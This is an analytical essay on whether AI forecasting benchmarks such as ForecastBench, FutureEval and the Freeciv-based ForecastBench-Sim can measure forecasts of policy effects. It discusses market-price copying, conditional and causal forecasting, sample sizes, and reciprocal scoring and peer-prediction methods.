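Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, responded to the ForecastBench announcement within days. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the announcement compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute had listed the same problem among its caveats, and said that the statistical extrapolation behind the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results from one by early December.

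FutureEval avoids this problem because its professionals compete each season. It also finds a gap too small to measure, which makes the parity claim more believable. Good Judgment cites FutureEval as evidence against parity, because it reported that professionals had led "by a large margin" in every contest. That was a fair description of the contests up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer 2026 results have made it out of date.

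Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters, who normally forecast in teams, worked largely alone and updated little. This is only partly right, because the second half of the 2024 exercise was a group stage. Still, nine days with as few as three forecasts on some questions falls well short of how such teams normally work. Human forecasters may also have improved since then with AI help. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate, and today's assistants are far better.

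A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that comparing a crowd's median with one model's forecast favours the humans, because the median usually beats most of the crowd's members. That was a good objection to the early results, but it applies less to Cassi, which combines several models, or to FutureEval's team of ten bots.

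The most serious dispute is about AI systems copying market prices. ForecastBench shows its entrants each market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt.

Dominus calculated what an entrant would score on market questions by simply copying the market forecast, and called this score the copier line. In August 2026 the line was 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below it, so most entrants would have done at least as well by submitting the market forecast unchanged. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

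Dominus's best-known figure comes from a stricter test, in which 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This test is a little harsh because it uses the market price on the due date, which no entrant saw and was slightly more accurate than the older price. Cassi and the superforecasters each beat that price significantly when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That reasoning works for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it was near the top of the same leaderboard.

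These results don't show that most entrants copied market prices. A forecaster who reasons well from the same news will often reach a probability close to the market price. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Copying market prices matters more for policy than for the leaderboard, because there is seldom a busy market on what a bill would do. Dominus compared versions of the institute's own test models with and without the market price. On market questions, they scored about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Those models also lacked access to news, so a modern system that searches the web should do much better than 51.5, but a leaderboard of systems that have seen the price can't measure how much better.

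The *Financial Times* ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s. This evidence is only suggestive, because the period included only about a dozen decisions and Good Judgment has an interest in the result.

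Index scores from different months can't be compared. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported in April 2026 that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Dominus traces the fall to the conversion formula, which adds the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The pool had become harder, so everyone's index dropped.

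Together, the two contests support the claim that the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as small teams of top human forecasters on short-term questions. Neither contest shows that the AI systems are more accurate.

### Events are not effects

ForecastBench and FutureEval test predictions of what will happen. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, criticizes the benchmarks for including questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. Good Judgment also cites two market questions from the institute's own announcement, on whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says its clients bring it different problems, with little data and no close precedent.

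Tournaments include questions about government, but these are usually about whether an official will do something. As with forecasting whether a treaty will be ratified, being good at such questions doesn't show that a system can forecast a policy's effects.

De Neufville says the main advantage of AI forecasters is the amount of research they can do. An AI system can do in half an hour what would take a skilled person a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage should help with parts of a policy forecast, such as finding every earlier version of a law and what happened after each. It helps less with the counterfactual, because no document records what would have happened without the policy.

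The results on numeric questions are more hopeful, since policy effects are usually quantities. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. There were fewer than thirty numeric questions, however, and Metaculus advises readers not to rely on results from so few. ForecastBench planned to add questions about quantities in autumn 2026, which could show whether the advantage is real.

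### Trouble with "if"

Policy questions usually contain an "if", and AI systems seem to have handled such conditional questions badly until recently. Alexander reports, from conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions in November 2026. They expected a new benchmark to give better evidence within a few months.

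Alexander's account gives no figures and links to no paper. The closest published result is older and comes from the ForecastBench paper. Half of the questions in the original set for AI models paired two events, such as share prices reaching a record and the United States entering a recession, and the model had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Karger and colleagues found that the models did much worse on these paired questions. With the pairs included, GPT-4o, the best of the models, had an overall Brier score of 0.130.

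The superforecasters never saw the pairs, so Karger and colleagues calculated answers for them by treating the two events as unrelated and multiplying the probabilities. Someone who gave 30% to a recession and 40% to a record would get 12% for both. This method is crude, since recessions make records less likely. Even so, the superforecasters' overall score with the pairs included was 0.076, and their lead over the best model was wider than on single questions alone. On the pairs, the models lost to forecasts that ignored the connection between the events. But these models were from 2024, and current ones are much better at reasoning.

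A pair question provides enough to calculate a conditional forecast, because P(Y|X) is the probability of both events divided by the probability of X. The division can turn a small error into a large one. In FutureSearch's example about a training pause, Claude gave the pause a 1.5% chance and gave a billion-dollar disaster a 62% chance if the pause happened. The probability of both is 0.015 × 0.62, or 0.93%. Suppose another forecaster also gives the pause 1.5%, but puts the probability of both events at 0.43%. The two forecasts of both events differ by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.000025 on a Brier score, but the second forecaster's conditional probability is 29%, less than half of Claude's.

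A tournament that scores pairs could therefore rate these two forecasters as equally good even though they would give a policymaker very different advice. Scoring the conditional forecast directly would distinguish them, but only if a pause passes, which is rare. Even a good conditional forecast is not a causal one, and Lee and colleagues use simulated worlds to test conditional and causal forecasting separately.

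### Does short-run skill last?

ForecastBench has collected long-range forecasts since it began, which few other contests have started to do. Its first questions came out in July 2024, so the three-year forecasts on its database questions will come due in July 2027 and the ten-year forecasts in 2034. The results will directly measure how quickly an AI system's accuracy declines as it forecasts further ahead. However, the systems will be very old by then, and the questions are about levels, such as the number of protests in a country, and do not compare policies.

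We don't yet know whether this skill carries over to long-run policy questions, but there are reasons to doubt that it will do so fully. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people get better at forecasting by making predictions and seeing what happens, which they can almost never do with questions about the distant future. Forecasters may also learn habits that work only in the short run. For example, the rule "things will change more slowly than you think" works well for the next three months but may mislead them about the next twenty years.

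AI forecasters also favor the status quo, sometimes because people instruct them to. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. This works well in FutureEval, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 resolved as "no". But suppose a carbon tax lowers emissions by a further 2% each year, compared with what they would have been without it. After three months the difference is about 0.5%, too small to notice among the ordinary ups and downs. After ten years it is 18%. A forecaster trained on three-month questions would learn that such taxes make no visible difference, which is true at three months but not at ten years.

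This weakness has already appeared in forecasts of AI progress. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI had solved one by November. Questions about the effects of an AI law fall in the field where these systems' short-run forecasting habits have worked worst.

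Evidence on long-range human forecasts is scarce. Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The specialists were better at forecasting proliferation but had no advantage on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for proliferation. This suggests that the rate of decline depends on the subject, so no single adjustment can predict ten-year accuracy from a three-month record. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than most, and none of the forecasts involved estimating the effect of a policy.

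The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, to forecast long-term risks to humanity. They also answered short-term questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall.

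The two groups tied on short-run accuracy, so their scores give no reason to trust one group's long-run forecasts over the other's, as people had hoped they would. Comparing individuals might reveal more. If the most accurate people on the 38 questions tended to give similar forecasts for the end of the century, that would be weak evidence for those forecasts. It would be weak because these people could share a habit that makes forecasts more accurate over three years but less accurate over eighty. For example, someone who always expects little change would score well on most short-term questions and also give every catastrophe a low probability, whether or not those probabilities were right.

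### How many laws would a comparison need?

If tournaments began to score forecasts of policy effects, an evaluator could compare two AI systems by having both forecast the effects of the same laws. For each law, the evaluator would subtract one system's Brier score from the other's. The average of these differences estimates the gap in skill, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how much the gap varies from law to law.

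If the true gap is δ, the number of independent questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often the evaluator declares a winner when the systems are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real gap of size δ four times out of five.

A standard deviation of 0.1 is reasonable for systems that mostly agree. If one says 55%, the other says 45% and the event is a toss-up, the difference in their Brier scores is either +0.1 or −0.1. With σ = 0.1, the requirement is:

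| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31 |
| 0.025 (superforecasters and the public in 2024) | 125 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
| 0.005 (roughly Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions) | 3,136 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A gap of 0.01 is large enough to matter, and reliably detecting it takes 784 questions, which a few rounds of ForecastBench can supply. Nobody has 784 comparable laws with known effects. Harrington and colleagues' sample had only 25 rules, enough to reliably detect a gap no smaller than about 0.056.

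For the three American state laws that require AI developers to report incidents, it is about 0.16. On ForecastBench in 2024, the superforecasters beat the strategy of always answering 50% by 0.154. So even if we knew the true effects of all three laws, they probably couldn't distinguish a superforecaster from someone who answers "50%" to everything. (The formula is too optimistic for samples this small, which makes matters worse.)

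An evaluator who tries to reach 784 by asking many questions about each law, such as its effects on incidents, costs, new companies and lawsuits, can't count each question as independent, because the answers are related. A system that underestimates how strictly a regulator will enforce a law is likely to be wrong about most of its effects. If there are m questions per law and the score differences within a law have an average correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to divide the total number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the equivalent number of independent questions.

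With 260 questions on each of the three laws and a correlation of only 0.1 between questions on the same law, the divisor is 1 + 259 × 0.1 = 26.9. The 780 questions are therefore worth about 29 independent ones. Adding more questions on these laws would hardly help, because at that correlation they can never be worth more than 3/0.1 = 30 independent ones. The evaluator would need to add laws whose effects don't depend on the same regulators, companies or economic conditions.

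## Can simulated worlds score the path not taken?

To score causal forecasts, an evaluator can save a computer game, change one thing in a copy and run both versions. The evaluator then observes both the outcome with the change, Y(1), and the outcome without it, Y(0). We can observe only one of these for a real law, because a legislature can't both pass it and reject it.

Suppose a simulated country has 300 gold. The evaluator saves this position and runs it forward sixty turns twice, once unchanged and once with 500 gold added at the start. The country ends with 900 gold in the first run and 1,600 in the second, so the gift raised the final treasury by 700, perhaps because the country invested some of it. The evaluator can score forecasts made from the saved position on both final treasuries and on the difference between them. Simulation also helps with the shortage of comparable laws, because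 the evaluator can always generate another world.

### What if the river had dried up?

People took a test like this before AI systems did. IARPA, the research branch of the American intelligence agencies, wanted analysts to get better at judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that organisations often base their lessons on such judgments, although hardly anyone had measured their accuracy. The FOCUS programme used simulations to measure it.

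One of them was the strategy game Civilization V, in which players build rival empires. The researchers let the computer play against itself and gave forecasters a report on the game. In one game, the Inca were by far the most powerful empire after 500 turns, and the question was whether they still would have been if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers reran the game many times under each condition, so they knew the average effect of the change.

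Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round, in which 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions across four simulations. Their accuracy was 0.6 standard deviations above that of a control group of students training as intelligence analysts. Members of the public came second, at 0.37 standard deviations above the control group. They had been screened with intelligence and personality tests, and the research firm Raytheon BBN had taught them a structured method. Ezra Karger, one of the superforecasters, later helped create ForecastBench-Sim. Before he read the report, he took 50 practice games with six civilizations each and counted how often each outcome occurred among the 300 cases.

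In the hardest simulation, which was also the closest to policy, forecasters saw data on an invented disease in one county of an island and had to estimate how it would have spread across the whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters again beat the other teams, while epidemiologists who made their own predictions were "way off", according to one of the researchers. The researchers had published none of these results when Quartz reported them in 2020.

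A later FOCUS experiment suggests that forecasting what happens and forecasting what would have happened may be different skills. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, had teams of three answer 18 counterfactual questions and tried various ways of combining their answers. Error fell slightly when they included each person's first forecast along with the revised one, and rose slightly when they gave more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes. The differences were tiny, so this is only a hint that tournament scores may be a poor way to pick policy forecasters.

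FOCUS asked about games that forecasters had already seen played, which is like asking what an old law achieved, but a legislator needs the forecast before the vote. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a project closer to that situation. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams of scientists studied four simulated societies, tried to work out their hidden causes, and then predicted their future and prescribed policies. According to the paper, the results revealed the limits of current quantitative social science.

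### Forecasting a game of Freeciv

ForecastBench-Sim, released in June 2026, tests AI systems on Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. Lee and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Computer players run a game, and the evaluators save it at turn 60.
2. The forecaster receives a report of roughly 300 lines, with maps. It lists each civilization's cities, technologies, treasury and territory, how these have changed, and events such as changes of government. The forecaster can't search the web.
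3. The forecaster answers questions about seven later dates, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. A yes-or-no question might ask whether the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The matching numeric question asks how many they will have, and the forecaster gives five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.
4. The game continues, and software scores the yes-or-no answers with the Brier score and the numeric ones with the CRPS, which it divides by a fixed range so that cities and gold are on a common scale.

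The game was difficult for the models. Among the nine that Lee and colleagues examine most closely, average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The nine models' average rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to a peak of 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210, so always answering 50% would have beaten the average model at both later dates. The error on numeric questions grew steadily and was 4.8 times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The models answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly, so misreading the report doesn't explain this. All nine are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may do better.

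The main test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions, but they come from only 11 worlds. If score differences within a world have a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example of three state laws, those questions give about as much information as 107 independent ones. With simulated worlds, at least, the evaluator can fix this by running more games.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether models that do well in the game do well on real questions. They ranked 30 models on ForecastBench-Sim and on the database questions of the real-world ForecastBench. The rank correlation was 0.43 (p = 0.018), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210.

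The agreement is moderate, and general ability could explain much of it. Game scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI benchmarks on many kinds of tasks. The 0.43 figure is for plain forecasts of what will happen. Nobody can calculate the equivalent for causal forecasts, because there is no real-world ranking to compare with.

### A republic, 500 gold and a placebo

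For the causal questions, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game and either turned a civilization's government into a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made two forecasts, one without being told of the change and one after being told. The intervention gain is how much better the second forecast scores than the first when both are compared with what happened in the changed game.

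All nine models gained on average from both kinds of information, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. But a model can gain without understanding the effect at all. Suppose an event has a 70% chance whether or not the government changes. A model gives it 40%, is told about the republic, wrongly infers that this makes the event more likely, and raises its forecast to 60%. Its expected Brier score improves from 0.30 to 0.22, a larger gain than any model's average in the real test. Yet it predicted an effect of 20 percentage points when the true effect was zero. The score improved because the first forecast was too low, and any increase short of 100% would have improved it.

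A placebo test rules out the simpler explanation that the word "if" changes how a model forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was almost the same with a condition that changed nothing (0.165) as with no condition (0.169), but it worsened to 0.360 with the real change of government. Opus was therefore reacting to the content of the change, as Lee and colleagues conclude.

But 0.360 is a poor score. A model can score this badly and still show a positive gain if the change of government makes the game much harder to predict. For example, if a model lowers its forecast from 80% to 60% when told about the republic, and the event then doesn't happen, its score improves from 0.64 to 0.36, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50%. A policymaker who asked it about the republic would have received a confident and mostly wrong answer.

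### Running the same world a thousand times

So far, ForecastBench-Sim scores each forecast against a single run of the game, so the score depends a lot on luck. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% is exactly right, but in three runs out of ten the event doesn't happen and a forecast of 50% scores better.

Lee and colleagues propose running each saved game many times with different random numbers, and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. Call the true chance q, the forecast p and the frequency over N runs q̂. Then

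expected (p − q̂)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/N.

The last term is the part of the Brier score that comes from chance, divided by the number of runs. With one run, the two forecasters' expected scores are 0.21 and 0.25. With 100 runs, they are 0.002 and 0.042, so the better forecaster is much easier to identify.

Repeated runs matter even more for measuring an effect, because both branches contain luck. Suppose a change raises the chance of some event from 60% to 70%. The standard error of the measured effect depends on the number of runs of each version:

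| Runs of each version | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 |
| 100 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 |

An evaluator would need around a thousand runs of each version to measure this 10-point effect well. The resulting answer key would be better than economists can usually get, because the versions differ only in the change and in luck. No poor comparison group biases the estimate, and more runs can make the noise as small as needed. The evaluator could then score forecasters on the effect itself, which would expose the model that gained by being wrong about the republic.

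A large collection of games would also let us separate conditional forecasts from interventional ones. Some civilizations become republics without the evaluator's intervention. They must have discovered the necessary technology, so they may be ahead of their rivals in other ways, and P(success | republic) could be high even if republics are no better than other governments. Comparing these games with ones where the evaluator imposed a republic would show whether an AI system's forecasts distinguish the two cases. The first release of ForecastBench-Sim includes neither this comparison nor the repeated runs.

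### When growth stops

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 28 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their accuracy on the game's numeric questions, and found a problem that had not shown up in the yes-or-no questions. More capable models tended to be more accurate at 30 turns (rank correlation 0.67) but less accurate at 210 turns (−0.42). The second correlation is highly uncertain (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02), but the pattern appeared elsewhere too.

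The trouble comes from quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop. Suppose a treasury has doubled every 30 turns, from 100 to 200 to 400 gold, and models must forecast its size 210 turns later. A weak model might extend a straight line and put the top of its range at 1,800. A stronger one recognises the doubling and stretches its range upwards to allow for the 51,200 gold that continued doubling would produce. Then a war leaves the treasury at 300. Both ranges are too high, but the stronger model's is much further off. In the game, treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds.

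To test this explanation, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reduced transmission. They gave the models only the rising part, as unlabelled numbers. More capable models made worse forecasts (−0.62), but they made better ones (+0.61) when the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar crash. A sudden reversal therefore doesn't cause the problem unless the growth before it is accelerating.

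Real data on Covid-19 cases, hyperinflation and American house prices before the 2008 crash gave similar results. Merrill and colleagues chose those episodes because the growth was known to have ended, which favours their hypothesis. Their best evidence therefore comes from measles, for which they used all 1,339 suitable combinations of American state and season from 1928 to 1962. More capable models did better when forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at twenty weeks (−0.41). This reversal did not appear for influenza, which rises less steeply.

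Telling the models what the numbers represented sometimes helped. When they were given the country and start date of a Covid-19 outbreak, more capable models again forecast better than less capable ones. This may be leakage, though, since the models had presumably read how those outbreaks went. For hyperinflation, the extra information made no difference. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it followed the trend anyway and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

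Most forecasting leaderboards would miss this failure. When Merrill and colleagues converted the game's numeric forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts about a single threshold, more capable models scored better (+0.50). In the treasury example, scoring only whether there will be more than 500 gold penalises the two models' mistakes about equally, regardless of how much probability they gave to 5,000 or 50,000. The CRPS covers every threshold, so it penalises the higher range. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score of this kind alongside the usual one.

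This matters for long-run policy because many policies are meant to stop something that is growing quickly. To estimate the effect of the AI incident-reporting law, a forecaster has to predict incidents without it, which is where it is most tempting to predict runaway growth. Suppose the true fifth-year figures are 300 incidents without the law and 240 with it, as before. A system that correctly forecasts 240 with the law but 600 without it will estimate that the law prevented 360 incidents instead of 60. If it instead doubles both true figures, it will get the percentage reduction right but still overstate the number prevented by a factor of two.

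Telling AI systems to expect growth to stop would be a poor remedy, because forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI progress year after year. The results may also understate how well the systems that policymakers use can forecast. The models in these tests had no access to news, many of the series had no labels, and none of the models was newer than Claude Opus 4.6. But searching the news may help less at five years than at three months, because a five-year forecast also depends on changes that aren't in the news yet.

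### From Freeciv to a legislature

Alexander makes the best argument for taking Freeciv seriously. The real world is harder to forecast than the game, but the gaps in accuracy between a system's plain, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in both. If a system's error doubled from plain to causal questions in the game, we would know roughly how far to discount its tournament record when it forecasts a policy's effect. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has yet measured the gap in the game.

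Success at forecasting in Freeciv may not mean success at forecasting real policies. Players can't change the game's rules, and its computer opponents follow scripts. When the evaluator imposes a republic, nobody lobbies against it or looks for a loophole, and no court strikes it down. A gift of gold takes effect without anyone having to comply. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that skill in the game may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like opponents, and they describe the two interventions as demonstrations.

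There is also no useful human benchmark yet. Ten people answered 24 numeric questions in a pilot, and their combined forecast had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers. FOCUS showed that skilled people can do better than students at such tasks, but they had practice games, teammates and far more time.

For now, the game is more useful for finding faults than for certifying skill. A system that can't separate the effect of becoming a republic from the traits of civilizations that become republics is unlikely to do better with a carbon tax, where there are more confounders and less data. Passing the test shows only that a system can separate the two when the rules are simple and stable. Epidemic simulators, which Lee and colleagues suggest adding, would be closer to real policy, since governments do close schools.

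### When language models play the public

Researchers also build simulations in which language models play citizens, consumers or governments. These simulations look much more like a society than Freeciv does, but their results are forecasts of what a law would do. Those forecasts still have to be scored, whereas Freeciv supplies the answers we use for scoring.

An evaluator could save a simulated public and run it twice, as with Freeciv, once with the law and once without. The difference would be the law's true effect on that simulated public. But we want the effect on real people, and it is uncertain how well the simulation resembles them. Using it as an answer key would reward AI systems for predicting how another language model behaves.

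Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that simulated human behaviour with interacting language-model agents. Many checked their results by asking whether the behaviour seemed believable, or by comparing it loosely with well-known social patterns. A model can pass the second kind of check by reproducing patterns described in its training data. In one study, agents played countries and the researchers checked whether their alliances and declarations of war were historically plausible, which should be easy for a model trained on history books. Larooij and Törnberg argue that using language models may make such simulations harder to validate than older ones with simple rules.

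A recent simulation of AI policy shows how far a simulation's output can be from a measurement of a policy's effect. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts with short stories about harms from AI in the United States about five years from now. A language model rewrites each story as if certain policies were in force, and a model adjusted to match ordinary people's ratings rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version. The 31 possible measures for political manipulation, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI, can be combined in about two billion ways. A search algorithm looks for combinations that reduce the rated harm, cost little and are popular.

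Barnett and colleagues say that their ratings reflect perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction, and they intend the method for choosing which policies to study further. It seems well suited to that. But if the model that rewrites the stories wrongly depicts disclosure rules as stopping manipulation, raters will perceive less harm and the search will recommend those rules. Running more simulations would make the result more precise without correcting the error.

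## Can a forecast be scored without waiting for any outcome?

Some methods can score a forecast without a real, estimated or simulated outcome. They compare a forecaster's answers either with other people's answers or with the forecaster's own answers to related questions. They can produce a score on the day of the forecast, even for a law whose effects will take ten years to appear, whereas a proxy question can't be scored until an early outcome is known. These methods rely on assumptions about the forecasters instead of an outcome, and some of those assumptions look doubtful when the forecasters are AI systems.

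### Predicting what another panel will say

The best-tested method is reciprocal scoring, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. They pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

Suppose you believe an incident-reporting law will cut serious AI incidents by 20%. If you expect the other team to be skilled, know what you know and report what they believe, your best guess of their median is also about 20%, so you gain nothing by giving a different answer. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own answer.

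There can be more than one equilibrium. In an example from the paper, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If the other two say zero, the third should too, so all three saying zero is as stable as all three doing the modelling. This changes if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer. The other two then have to do the modelling to match that answer.

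Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure report, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Fifty copies of one AI model would help much less, because they would tend to find and miss the same reports.

To test the method on questions with answers, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to compete on accuracy, to compete on matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, or to enter a lottery that ignored their forecasts. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, the medians were:

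- −0.53 for people scored on the outcomes
- −0.52 for people scored against the panel
- −0.34 for people in the lottery

The tiny gap between the first two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.40). On a measure that used the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the people scored on outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as ordinary scoring. But the superforecasters were competing on the real outcomes, so everyone else had an accurate panel to predict. Nobody can select a panel for its accuracy on the true effects of laws.

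### Thirteen pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method on policy effects. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year. They also estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies, with all else equal. This wording requires an interventional forecast, because a policy adopted immediately can't be a sign that the epidemic got worse first.

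The published forecasts allow two calculations of each policy's effect. One takes the median of the forecasters' own estimates of deaths averted. The other subtracts the median forecast of deaths with the policy from the median forecast without it. The results for 2020 include:

| Policy | Median estimate of deaths averted | Difference between median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and stay-at-home order together | 48,000 | 48,800 |
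| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The choice of calculation matters most for the vaccine prize, which either has no effect in 2020 or saves as many lives as the first column lists for closing schools. An evaluator would need to choose the calculation in advance.

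The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This shows that the method can produce stable answers, though they may still be wrong. The median forecast for 2020 without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. This miss doesn't refute the estimated policy effects, because an error that affects the forecasts with and without a policy equally cancels out when they are compared. But people who expected too small an epidemic probably also underestimated how many deaths a policy could prevent.

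Later research partly supports the forecasters' ratings. One European study also found that limits on large gatherings were among the less effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had rated those the best single policy. The forecasters were considering a stricter order than most American states imposed, so the comparison is only approximate.

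Some forecasters tried to predict the other team's forecasts instead of the truth. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey, 7 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the average difference at only about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range risks, where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. It also proposes using the method to judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful.

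### Peer prediction and markets that settle themselves

A basic flaw in paying people to match one another's forecasts is that it can reward them for hiding what they know. Suppose you have seen an unpublished audit that lowers your forecast of a law's success from 60% to 30%. If your peer hasn't seen it and will say 60%, you earn more by saying 60% than by saying 30%.

Peer prediction tries to fix this by rewarding answers that help to predict other people's answers. The version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* needs two participants and a third party, called the expert. The expert first gives a probability for the second participant's answer, then reads the first participant's answer and gives a new probability. The first participant's score is

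ln(new probability of the second answer / old probability of the second answer).

Suppose the first participant's answer leads the expert to raise its estimate of the chance that the second participant will say "the law worked" from 50% to 80%. If the second participant does say so, the first scores ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. An answer that gives the expert no new information scores zero. If everyone starts from the same beliefs about how the answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately stable when those beliefs differ, as long as the pool is large and diverse. Their theorems don't cover participants who collude.

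A self-resolving market, proposed by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, also combines everyone's information into one forecast. It works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all earlier forecasts, adds private evidence and gives a new probability.
2. After each forecast, the organiser ends the market with some fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be last.
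3. The organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the truth, and pays people according to how much they improved on the forecast before theirs. The last few people get a flat fee.

If you move the forecast from 50% to 60% and the market ends at 70%, your score is 0.7 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.06. If the market ends at 40%, you lose about the same amount. If everyone repeats the first forecast, everyone scores zero, so that equilibrium is at least unattractive.

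The last forecaster's prediction can be used in place of the outcome because that person knows everything the earlier forecasters revealed, plus more. An earlier forecaster could try to mislead the last one with a false report, but enough independent evidence from later forecasters would outweigh it. The proof assumes that all forecasters are rational, start from the same beliefs and have at least some useful evidence. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the outcome is known, which isn't true if two forecasters rely on the same flawed study.

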